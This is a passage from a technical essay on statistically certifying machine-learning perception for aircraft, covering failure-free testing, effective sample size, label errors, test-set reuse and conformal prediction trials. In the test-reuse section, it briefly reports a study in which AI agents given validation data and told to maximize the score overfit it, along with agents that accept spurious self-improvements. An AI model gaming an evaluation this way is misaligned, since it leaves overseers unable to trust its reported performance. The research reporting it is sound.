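| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 billion |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 47 million | $1.5\times10^{14}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | $1.5\times10^{18}$ |

At an error rate of $10^{-9}$, Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many tests as the exact calculation. At ten images a second, filming would take nearly five billion years instead of nine and a half. The inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much scatter as a fair coin produces, and rare errors scatter far less. The loss is modest at high error rates. Pai used a two-sided version to get 26,393 samples for a runway-sign detector that may miss about one image in eight, and acknowledges that the figure is pessimistic. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would give roughly 6,800. An applicant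 with a severe target who used Hoeffding's inequality would conclude that testing is infeasible at error rates several orders of magnitude higher than those at which it actually becomes infeasible.

The probabilities in the table are per prediction. If every wrong frame counted as a failure, the camera that takes ten images a second would need about 108 million failure-free images to meet the target for minor conditions, and $1.1\times10^{14}$ for catastrophic ones. These images would also need labels. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in a paper on whether redundant perception systems make automated driving easier to test, estimated that labelling one street image by hand costs between €0.775 and €22.50 at 2019 German wages. At those prices, labelling 30 million images would cost €23 million to €675 million, which an aircraft program might be able to afford, and labelling three billion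 would cost €2.3 billion to €68 billion.

The developer must settle the number of tests in advance. Suppose the plan is to stop after 3,000 clean tests, but to continue to 4,700 if one error turns up and accept the model if there are no more. Either rule on its own has about a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure probability is exactly $10^{-3}$. The combined plan passes it almost 8% of the time, because the model has two chances to pass. Splitting $\delta$ between the two stopping points fixes this, but requires somewhat more tests.

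### How much confidence to require

Most statistical work uses 95% confidence by habit, and the aviation targets don't justify that choice. A 95% confidence level leaves up to a 5% chance that the bound is false, which is 50 million times the catastrophic target of $10^{-9}$.

Raising the confidence level increases the number of tests needed by a relatively small factor. Since $\log(10^9)$ is 20.7, a confidence of $1-10^{-9}$ takes about seven times as many failure-free tests as 95%. To bound the failure probability at $10^{-9}$, that means 21 billion tests instead of 3 billion.

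The 5% is also less alarming than it looks, because it applies to a model right at the limit. A model with $c$ times the allowed failure probability passes a failure-free test with probability $\delta^c$. At 95% confidence, that is one chance in 400 for a model twice as bad as allowed, and about one in ten trillion for a model ten times as bad. The probability that a given model passes and then errs on its next input is $p(1-p)^n$. Whatever $p$ is, this never exceeds about $1/(en)$, where $e$ is 2.718, which comes to 12% of the limit. The worst case of $\varepsilon + \delta$, which assumes that a false bound can be wrong by any amount, is therefore far too pessimistic for this kind of test. (What share of the models that pass are bad is another question, and depends on how good the submitted models were to begin with.)

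A certifier should arguably require more than 95% confidence, because every aircraft of a type carries the same model and a bad one would affect the whole fleet. A confidence of 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests as 95% and reduces the chance of passing a model twice as bad as allowed to one in a million. Raising the confidence to $1-10^{-9}$ would probably add little, because $\delta$ covers only bad luck in the draw of test images. The chance that the images were unrepresentative or the labels wrong is surely greater than one in a billion, and drawing more images in the same way does not reduce it.

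### Video frames and effective sample size

The table counts independent samples, and a video contains far fewer of those than it has frames. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If $n$ samples come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Even weak correlation within groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 reduces it to 29% of the nominal size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports a more extreme case in an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tended to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong, with a correlation near 0.9. The benchmark was equivalent to only 127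 to 133 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation widened the 95% interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

For a series in which each value depends on the one before, *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses the approximation $n_{\text{eff}} \approx n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between neighbours. At $\rho = 0.8$, 18,000 values are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones. If errors on neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.99, an hour of video with 36,000 frames would be equivalent to about 180 independent frames.

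Treating dependent records as independent produces confidence intervals that are often wrong. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, estimated the average error of frozen predictors on records from air-quality, ozone and weather stations. Over 250 trials, nominal 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the later measured error 90%, 74% and 50% of the time, respectively. Using an effective sample size raised these figures to 94%, 88% and 71%. Dependence explains only part of the shortfall, because the predictors also had to generalize to other stations or later years.

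A test set's effective size depends on the correlation between errors, which can differ from the correlation between images, so a dataset has no single effective size. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 clustered rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score, and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. A safety test with no failures provides no data for estimating the correlation between errors.

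Gottschalk and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping only one frame for every one to ten metres driven, a spacing they call an ad hoc assumption. For a runway detector, it is safer to count whole landing approaches instead of frames. If a model makes no errors in $b$ independent approaches, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability of any error during an approach is at most $\log(1/\delta)/b$, however strongly the frames within an approach depend on one another. Durand and colleagues set a limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach for their runway detector, and showing at 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take 30,000 error-free approaches. These would have to be spread over many airports, days and seasons, because landings on one runway in one week share the same markings and similar light.

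### Errors in the labels

A test compares the model's answer with a label, and the label may be wrong, even in widely used image collections. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that the label differs from the most common answer among about 50 people for 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

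Labels for object detection, which is closer to what an aircraft camera does, have a different weakness because annotators overlook objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts look for unlabelled objects in four standard collections. The original labels missed 11.1% of objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers deliberately left out. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger objects whose class was fairly certain, the missing objects equalled 2.4% to 7.3% of the number originally labelled.

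Such label errors put a lower limit on the measured error rate. A perfect model would have a measured error rate of 0.8% on CIFAR-10, and no model could pass a test that allows no failures and is long enough to be useful. The obvious remedy is to recheck every image on which the model and the label disagree. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model tested on 30 million images produces about 30,000 disagreements, which people can review, and the review is worth doing. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong had a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

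Rechecking disagreements does not catch mistakes that the model and the annotator share. If both overlook a grey vehicle on a wet taxiway, the answer is counted as correct. To support a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, such shared mistakes would have to be rarer than one in ten million, and finding them means relabelling images on which the two agreed. Even careful relabelling is far from that standard. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right. In the collections that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled, using several annotators at each step, experts still found 3.8% to 11.6% of objects missing. Labels for an aircraft system should be better than these, because deciding whether a photograph shows a runway is much easier than telling apart a thousand classes, but they would have to be 380,000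 times better to get from 3.8% to one in ten million.

### Using a test set more than once

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a loop for safety-critical systems in which the developer trains a model, bounds its error, and, if the bound is too high, adds data and repeats the process. They warn that adding difficult cases can make the training data less representative of the operational distribution. Repeating the loop also makes the test set less reliable, because a model revised in response to test results is no longer independent of the test images.

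How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the developer learns from each attempt. Suppose an outside laboratory keeps the images and reports only that the model failed. The next model then depends on the test set only through that fact, and by the union bound, $\log(m/\delta)/p$ failure-free tests are enough for $m$ attempts. At 95% confidence, a hundred attempts require about 2.5 times as many tests as one. If the laboratory instead gives the developer the images that the model got wrong and the developer trains on them, the guarantee no longer holds.

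*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same counting argument to AI agents that develop models on their own. The agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 submissions, the allowance for error grew from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. In another experiment, the agents had access to the validation data and instructions to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

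Ordinary reuse does much less harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate from 30 candidates, using either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They also cite replications that collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new images, mostly because they differed from the old ones. There was little sign that years of reuse had made the original test sets unreliable.

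An inflation of 0.08 percentage points is negligible on a leaderboard, but as an error probability it is $8\times10^{-4}$, or 8,000 times a limit of $10^{-7}$. The models in that study erred on at least 4% of images, and the inflation would probably shrink along with the error rate, but the result can't be applied directly to severe targets. Automated development may also overfit test sets more than human developers have. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly kept the best of several candidate updates according to a 2,000-item benchmark. Of the accepted updates, 75, or nearly 20%, brought no real improvement. With a 10,000-item benchmark, there were still 71.

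Reusing a test set is riskier when the feedback is detailed. A safety test would normally report misses and false alarms separately, and break them down by weather and time of day. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that when a benchmark tracks the best score on a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of $\log k$, the test set has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, the logarithm is 14 and the square root is 1,000. They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. With task-by-task feedback, the attacker undeservedly ranked first on the reused data in 95% of trials, against 49% when it saw only new overall records. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem.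 A certifier can avoid it by keeping the final test images secret and using them once.

### Rare conditions

A test set drawn in proportion to actual operation contains few examples of rare conditions. If one image in 10,000 shows a sign covered in snow, 30 million images include about 3,000 of them. A failure-free result shows that the model errs on at most one snow-covered sign in 1,000, even though its average error rate over all conditions is below $10^{-7}$. In general, a condition that makes up a share $w$ of the images gets a bound $1/w$ times as high as the overall one. If the authorities applied the FAA's probability-1 convention to snow, all 30 million images would have to show snow-covered signs.

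Developers can instead test each condition separately and combine the results as $p = \sum_i w_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability in condition $i$ and $w_i$ is how often that condition occurs. This lets them include more images of snow than random sampling would. However, they need to know each $w_i$, and unlisted conditions get no test images. Random sampling can include unlisted conditions, but the chance is small if they are rare enough. If a situation occurs once in 30 million images and the model always fails in it, a random test of 30 million images has a 37% chance of missing it.

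## Conformal prediction: its guarantee and its trials

A held-out test normally gives a bound no lower than the model's true error rate, so if a network misjudges the distance to the runway too often, its developers can only improve it or give up the target. Conformal prediction also lets them make the output less precise. The system reports a range of distances instead of a single one, and wider ranges miss the truth less often. The developers choose an error rate $\alpha$, then use labelled data kept out of training (the calibration set) to determine how wide the ranges must be for the chance of a miss to be at most $\alpha$.

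### Split conformal prediction step by step

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It works with any trained model and has four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is large when the answer $y$ fits the model's output for input $x$ badly. For a distance, the score can be the absolute difference between $y$ and the model's estimate. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to class $y$.
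2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration points, using its true answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and take as the threshold
$$\hat q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$
where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input $x$, report the prediction set $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$, which contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

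Suppose a camera model estimates the distance to the runway, and its errors on 19 calibration images, each from a separate approach, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 28, 33, 39, 46 and 71 metres. For an error rate of 10%, $k$ is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 46 metres. If the model estimates 1,500 metres, the system reports a range from 1,454 to 1,546 metres. For an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 19 and the margin grows to 71 metres.

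The proof of coverage needs only exchangeability. Let $s_{\text{new}}$ be the score of the new input with its true answer. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, so are their $n+1$ scores, and the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. (Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks any ties.) The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when $s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}$, which means that the new score ranks $k$th or lower among the $n+1$. Therefore

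$$\Pr(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$, so the coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

The proof makes no assumption about the model or the shape of its errors. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger. The proof holds even if the scores are random noise, though the sets are then useless.

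### The smallest possible error rate

With 19 calibration points and an error rate of 1%, $k = \lceil 19.8 \rceil = 20$, but there are only 19 scores. The method then sets the threshold to infinity, so the range includes every distance. Coverage is 100%, but the range gives no information about where the runway is.

This happens whenever $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$. An error rate of $10^{-3}$ therefore requires at least 999 calibration points, $10^{-7}$ requires 9,999,999, and $10^{-9}$ requires 999,999,999. For the camera that takes ten images a second, meeting the per-prediction limits would require about 36 million calibration images for a minor condition and $3.6\times10^{13}$ for a catastrophic one.

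At this limit, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the worst example sets the width of every range. That makes the method sensitive to wrong labels. An annotator who typed 15,000 metres instead of 1,500 could add 13,500 metres to each side of every range. Rechecking the points with the highest scores would find such errors. Mistakes that the model and the annotator share get low scores and make the threshold too low.

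### Coverage once the calibration set is fixed

The guaranteed probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. But a manufacturer would calibrate once and install the same threshold in every aircraft of the type. If the calibration images happened to be easy, the ranges would be too narrow across the whole fleet.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) make this objection for hospitals in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They argue that the usual guarantee, which holds for calibration sets of any size, in effect assumes frequent recalibration with fresh data. They classified images of colon tissue into nine types with a coverage target of 90%. Of the calibration sets with 10 images, 19% gave coverage below 85%, while none of those with 200 images did.

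For i.i.d. data, the spread follows an exact law. The coverage of a fixed threshold is the share of the input distribution whose scores lie below it. If each calibration score is replaced by the share of the distribution that lies below it, the result is $n$ independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the $k$th smallest of them. Its distribution is

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

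where the brackets mean rounding down. For the tissue experiment with 10 images, this is $\mathrm{Beta}(10,1)$, and the chance of a coverage below 85% is $0.85^{10}$, or 20%, close to the measured 19%.

With 999 calibration points and an error rate of 1%, the coverage follows $\mathrm{Beta}(990,10)$, which has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The true miss rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and 1.6% for about one in twenty. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a thousand points sufficient for most purposes, since at an error rate of 10% the coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. A regulator may want to know more about the one threshold that an applicant submits.

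Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe how to get that assurance by running the method at a stricter error rate than the one required. The chance that the miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ is

$$\Pr(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson sum for held-out tests, with the number of test errors replaced by $n-k$, the number of calibration points above the threshold. With 999 calibration points, setting the threshold at the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%.

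The most cautious finite threshold is the largest score, with $k=n$. The sum is then $(1-\alpha)^n$, and reducing it to $\delta$ requires $n = \log(1/\delta)/\alpha$ calibration points, the same number as a test with no failures. For an error rate of $10^{-9}$ at 95% confidence, that is 3 billion points. Conformal prediction therefore saves no data compared with a held-out test at the same confidence.

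A looser formula can require far more calibration points. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a tutorial on robots and other autonomous systems, Lindemann and Deshmukh subtract $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the error rate $\alpha$ before calibrating. For $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, the result is positive only with more than $1.5\times10^{14}$ points, because the correction has the same square-root form as Hoeffding's inequality.

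The stronger guarantee seems worth requiring in aviation, even though the FAA's targets are average probabilities with no confidence level attached. $\alpha$ already includes the luck of the calibration draw, so it can be compared with those targets without adding a $\delta$. With the smallest possible calibration set, the chance that the miss rate exceeds $c$ times $\alpha$ is about $e^{-c}$, which is 37% for $c=1$, 5% for $c=3$ and 0.1% for $c=7$. Very unlucky draws are therefore rare, but if many manufacturers each calibrated once in this way, more than a third of them would operate a fleet that exceeds its limit. Meeting the limit with 95% confidence takes only about three times as much calibration data.

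The average guarantee needs only exchangeable data, whereas the Beta law needs i.i.d. data. If signs are photographed in random order at one randomly chosen airport, the average guarantee holds for the next sign at that airport, but it would be wrong to infer anything about coverage at other airports or to apply the Beta law to the fleet.

Small calibration sets arise in aeronautics even when the targets are modest. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) considers models that replace computationally demanding simulations in aircraft design. An engineer who predicts stress-related failures may want a separate error range for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have few data. The paper proposes a guarantee about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor, which stays informative for small calibration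 sets and approaches the standard guarantee as the sets grow. At severe targets it is limited in the same way as any other method that takes its threshold from the calibration scores, because the threshold cannot exceed the largest score.

### Coverage for each kind of input

The guarantee also averages over inputs, just as a failure probability does. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

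Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every possible input would rule this out. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) found that split conformal prediction automatically controls coverage for a fixed calibration set, but that exact coverage for each individual input is usually unattainable. Lei and Wasserman proved related results soon afterwards. In the version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give, the inputs vary continuously, so no exact input occurs twice. Any method that guarantees coverage for every input under every distribution must then return an infinitely long range with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A method that ignored the data and reported "any distance" with probability $1-\alpha$ and an empty set otherwise would do just as well.

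To see why, take any input $x$ and any answer $y$, and suppose the distribution changes slightly so that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, it produces exactly $x$ with the answer $y$. The guarantee must hold for this distribution too, so the method's set for $x$ must contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But a calibration set of $n$ points contains none of these added cases with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. The method must therefore include $y$ almost as often when the distribution has not changed. Since $y$ was arbitrary, the same holds for every answer. The result applies to well-behaved distributions as much as to strange ones, because the data do not let the method distinguish between them.

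A weaker requirement is coverage for every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $w$ of the distribution. A crude way to meet it is to keep the overall miss rate at or below $\alpha w$. The miss rate within such a group then cannot exceed $\alpha$, even if all the misses fall in it. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani showed in 2021 that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. Guaranteeing an error rate of $10^{-7}$ for every condition that occurs in at least one image in 10,000 would thus require an overall error rate of $10^{-11}$ and at least 100 billion calibration images.

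Developers can strengthen the guarantee by defining groups in advance. They sort the calibration points into, say, clear air, fog and snow, and compute a separate threshold for each. The exchangeability argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in every group. This fits the FAA's convention of assigning probability 1 to a condition the aircraft is designed for. However, the system has to identify which group a new image belongs to, and each group needs its own $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration points. At $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, snow alone would need about ten million images. The guarantee is also only an average within each group, so a detector could meet its target for snow overall but fail whenever there is snow on a runway at dusk.

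The same approach can give coverage for each true answer. The system does not know the true answer, so it compares each candidate answer with the calibration points that have that answer. If an answer has fewer than about $1/\alpha$ calibration points, every prediction set includes it.

A better score can also make coverage more even across inputs, though it doesn't guarantee coverage for each one. If the model estimates its own uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$, developers can divide each error by it before calibrating. The range becomes the estimate plus or minus $\hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, which is narrow for a clear image and wide for a blurred one. How much this evens out the coverage depends on how good $\hat\sigma$ is. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the measured coverage separately for each known group, and for small and large prediction sets.

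### Bounding a loss instead of a miss

Coverage counts all misses equally, whether a range misses the true distance by one metre or by a kilometre. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss that measures how bad the error is. The loss must have an upper limit $B$ and must not increase as the prediction set grows.

Let $\lambda$ be a setting that enlarges the sets, such as a margin in pixels, and let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the calibration set. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, use the rule

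$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$

which selects the smallest setting that passes. The term $B/(n+1)$ assumes the worst possible loss for the new input. With this choice, the expected loss on a new input is at most $\alpha$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the rule again needs $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, even if the calibration set shows no loss at all.

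The same expected loss can come from frequent small errors or rare severe ones. If the loss is the fraction of a signal's area that the box leaves out, an average of 0.1 could mean that the system cuts a tenth off every signal or that it misses one signal in ten completely. The developer has to choose a loss that distinguishes these cases.

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues, adds a confidence level and drops the requirement that the loss shrink as the sets grow. For each setting $\lambda$, it tests the hypothesis that the true expected loss exceeds $\alpha$, and it accepts only settings where the data lead it to reject that hypothesis. Testing many settings increases the chance of a false acceptance. Developers can divide the allowed error probability $\delta$ among the tests, or fix an order in advance, such as from the widest margin to the narrowest,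 and stop at the first setting that fails. With a fixed order, each test can use the full $\delta$, because a bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order is accepted, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The amount of data needed depends on the statistical test. When every calibration point has zero loss, the simplest test Angelopoulos and Bates give has a p-value of $e^{-2n\alpha^2}$, so it needs the same very large samples as Hoeffding's inequality. A sharper test has a p-value of $(1-\alpha)^n$ and needs only as many points as failure-free testing.

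Learn then Test can also control several risks at once. In one example, a system rejects unfamiliar inputs and gives prediction sets for the rest. The developer can require that it reject no more than 5% of familiar inputs and that its sets contain the truth for at least 90% of those it accepts. A landing camera that may withhold an output needs this kind of guarantee, because its designers care how often the outputs it does give are wrong.

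### Why coverage is not safety

A coverage guarantee becomes a safety guarantee only if the rest of the aircraft chooses an action that is safe for every answer in the prediction set. Harm then requires a miss, so the probability of harm per decision is at most $\alpha$. Such an action probably exists if the range runs from 1,454 to 1,546 metres, but there may be none if it runs from 200 to 2,000 metres, and the aircraft then has to abandon the approach. Every abandoned approach costs money and carries some risk of its own, and the coverage guarantee does not limit how many there are.

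The guarantee is weaker if the system acts only when the set is small and hands over to the pilots otherwise, because the misses may be concentrated among the small sets. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the system acts on one prediction in five. If all the misses are among those predictions, the system is wrong 5% of the time it acts. The developer would have to calibrate specifically for the accepted cases, as in the Learn then Test example.

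The misses also add up over time. At an error rate of 1%, the ten-images-a-second camera would produce about 360 misses an hour. As with held-out tests, developers can count whole approaches instead of frames, using the largest frame score in each approach as its calibration score. Meeting Durand and colleagues' limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach would then take at least 9,999 approaches. Meeting it with 95% confidence would take as many as a held-out test does. The margin would then be large enough for the worst frame of nearly every approach.

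### Trials on runways, railway signals and flight tests

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, report the trial closest to aviation practice in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). Their landing system finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to it, locates the runway's corners and computes the aircraft's position from them. The computation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so the box around the runway must contain all of it. They trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images, used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, and ran experiments on a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images.

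To study the detection of railway signals, Andéol and colleagues collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. They kept detections in each video at least five seconds apart to limit the correlation between images. An earlier paper, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), calls the dataset exploratory and the work a first step.

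*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behavior is only partly known. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second and then the other way. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares that prediction with states from earlier safe and unsafe runs. It misses an unsafe run if it doesn't raise the alarm at least a quarter of a second before the acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

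| Trial | What counts as success | Error rate chosen | Result | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouzou and colleagues | Box contains the whole runway, if detected | 30% | Coverage 73.9–77.1% | Box sides 11–16% longer |
| Andéol and colleagues, per signal | Box contains the whole signal, if detected | 10% | Coverage 92–100% | Box sides 33–96% longer |
| Andéol and colleagues, per image | Boxes contain at least three quarters of the signals | 10% | Coverage 87–91% | Box sides 8 to 26 times as long |
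| Andéol and colleagues, risk control | Small share of signal area left out | 10% | Average loss 9–12% | Box sides 1.6 to 13 times as long |
| Feldman and colleagues | Alarm in time, if the run becomes unsafe | Varied | Miss rate at or below the chosen rate | Alarm only |

Before calibration, the runway detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on average precision, the usual measure, which accepts a box that overlaps the runway enough. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Conformal prediction raised them to between 52.7% and 56.9% by adding an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels to each side of the box. The enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway in about a quarter of cases, which the chosen error rate allowed.

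Coverage was above target partly because the method calibrated each of a box's four sides separately, at an error rate of 7.5%, a quarter of the allowed 30%. By the union bound, the chance of a miss on at least one side is then at most 30%. This correction is too cautious because misses on different sides often occur together. Andéol and colleagues instead calibrated the largest of the four errors, which usually gave smaller boxes and coverage closer to the target.

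In the railway trial, the results depended heavily on whether signals the detector missed were counted. The per-signal guarantee covers only signals that the detector found, so a detector can do well by reporting only the easy ones. Andéol and colleagues trained one detector, YOLOv5, further on their own images. By the per-signal measure, it needed the smallest enlargement, with box sides 33% longer. When every signal in the image counted, it needed the largest, with sides up to 26 times as long. Two of the three detectors used without further training could not meet the 10% error rate for whole images, because enlarging boxes does not help where a detector has drawn none. Andéol and colleagues describe the boxes from the strictest per-image method as unusable in practice, while some of those from risk control were a reasonable size.

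The runway guarantee has the same limitation, because it covers only boxes that already match a runway. A safety case would have to separately bound the chance of missing the runway.

Two of the per-image coverages, both from the further-trained version of the detector DETR, were 87% instead of 90%. With calibration and test sets of 1,000 images each, coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a shortfall this large would occur only occasionally. It shows how far coverage from a single calibration can be from its target.

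For the flight-test monitor, Feldman and colleagues used 50 simulated unsafe runs per dataset, so the lowest miss rate they could choose was 1 in 51, or about 2%. They built the monitor from 10 datasets and tested it on 500 runs. The measured miss rate, averaged over datasets, stayed below the chosen rate throughout the range they tried. With 50 runs and a chosen rate of 10%, the Beta law would give a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across datasets. However, the law does not strictly apply to this monitor, because it uses the same runs for comparison and calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that such methods, known as full conformal prediction, cannot guarantee good coverage for a given dataset, although their counterexample uses a highly artificial score.

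The alarm shows how a modest error rate might still be useful, because its miss rate applies only to runs that become unsafe. If one manoeuvre in a thousand became unsafe, a 2% miss rate would leave two violations without warning per 100,000 manoeuvres. However, the warning comes only a quarter of a second ahead, which is about how long a person takes to react to a simple signal. The guarantee also does not cover false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues measured separately.

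Feldman and colleagues cite other uses of the method in robotics, such as predicting the paths of pedestrians, detecting faulty sensor readings and bounding the errors of models of a robot's motion. Lindemann and Deshmukh aim to set a lower limit on the probability that a whole run of a robot or vehicle meets a formal safety specification. They use statistics because exact verification of systems with learned components often does not scale or is too conservative. If each run lasts an hour, the error rate per run can be compared directly with an hourly target. Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-5}$, the limit for major conditions, would then take at least 99,999 runs, or more than 11 years of operation.

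### How the trials compare with the targets

The error rates in the image trials were 10% and 30%. The loosest per-prediction limit for the ten-images-a-second camera is $2.8\times10^{-8}$, about 3.6 million times lower than 10%. The limit for a catastrophic condition is a million times lower than that limit.

These trials were meant to demonstrate a method, and their error rates could have been lower. The largest calibration set in the railway trial had 1,914 images, which allows an error rate as low as about 0.05%. That rate is still about 19,000 times the loosest limit, and achieving it would have required larger boxes than those in the table.

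Zouzou and colleagues nevertheless see the method as "paving the way for certification" of machine learning in aerospace. They point out that it requires no change to training, works with existing models and gives a formal guarantee without assumptions about the shape of the errors. Other ways of measuring a detector's uncertainty, such as training several networks and comparing their answers, need more computation and give no such guarantee. Feldman and colleagues add that a pilot can easily interpret a stated miss rate. Andéol and colleagues suggest that the size of the calibrated boxes can also be used to compare detectors, since it reflects the quality of the underlying model.

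The case for conformal prediction is strongest where an error rate of a few percent or a few per thousand is useful, as it may be for a warning or for one of several independent checks. A developer can then get a valid range from a few thousand labelled images. No bound computed from the training data has provided such a range for a comparable detector. At the aviation limits for a single prediction, conformal prediction needs at least a third as much data as a held-out test at 95% confidence, and the same amount when both methods must meet the same confidence level. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes can be larger than necessary and that the guarantee depends on calibration images matching the conditions of use.

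## When operational data differ from test data

Generalization bounds, held-out tests and conformal prediction all use one set of data to draw a conclusion about another, and all assume that the two sets match. A new airport or a new season can break both the i.i.d. assumption and the weaker condition of exchangeability. A failure-free test on 30 million images of summer landings in France supports a failure probability of at most $10^{-7}$ under those conditions, but it sets no limit for January landings in Norway.

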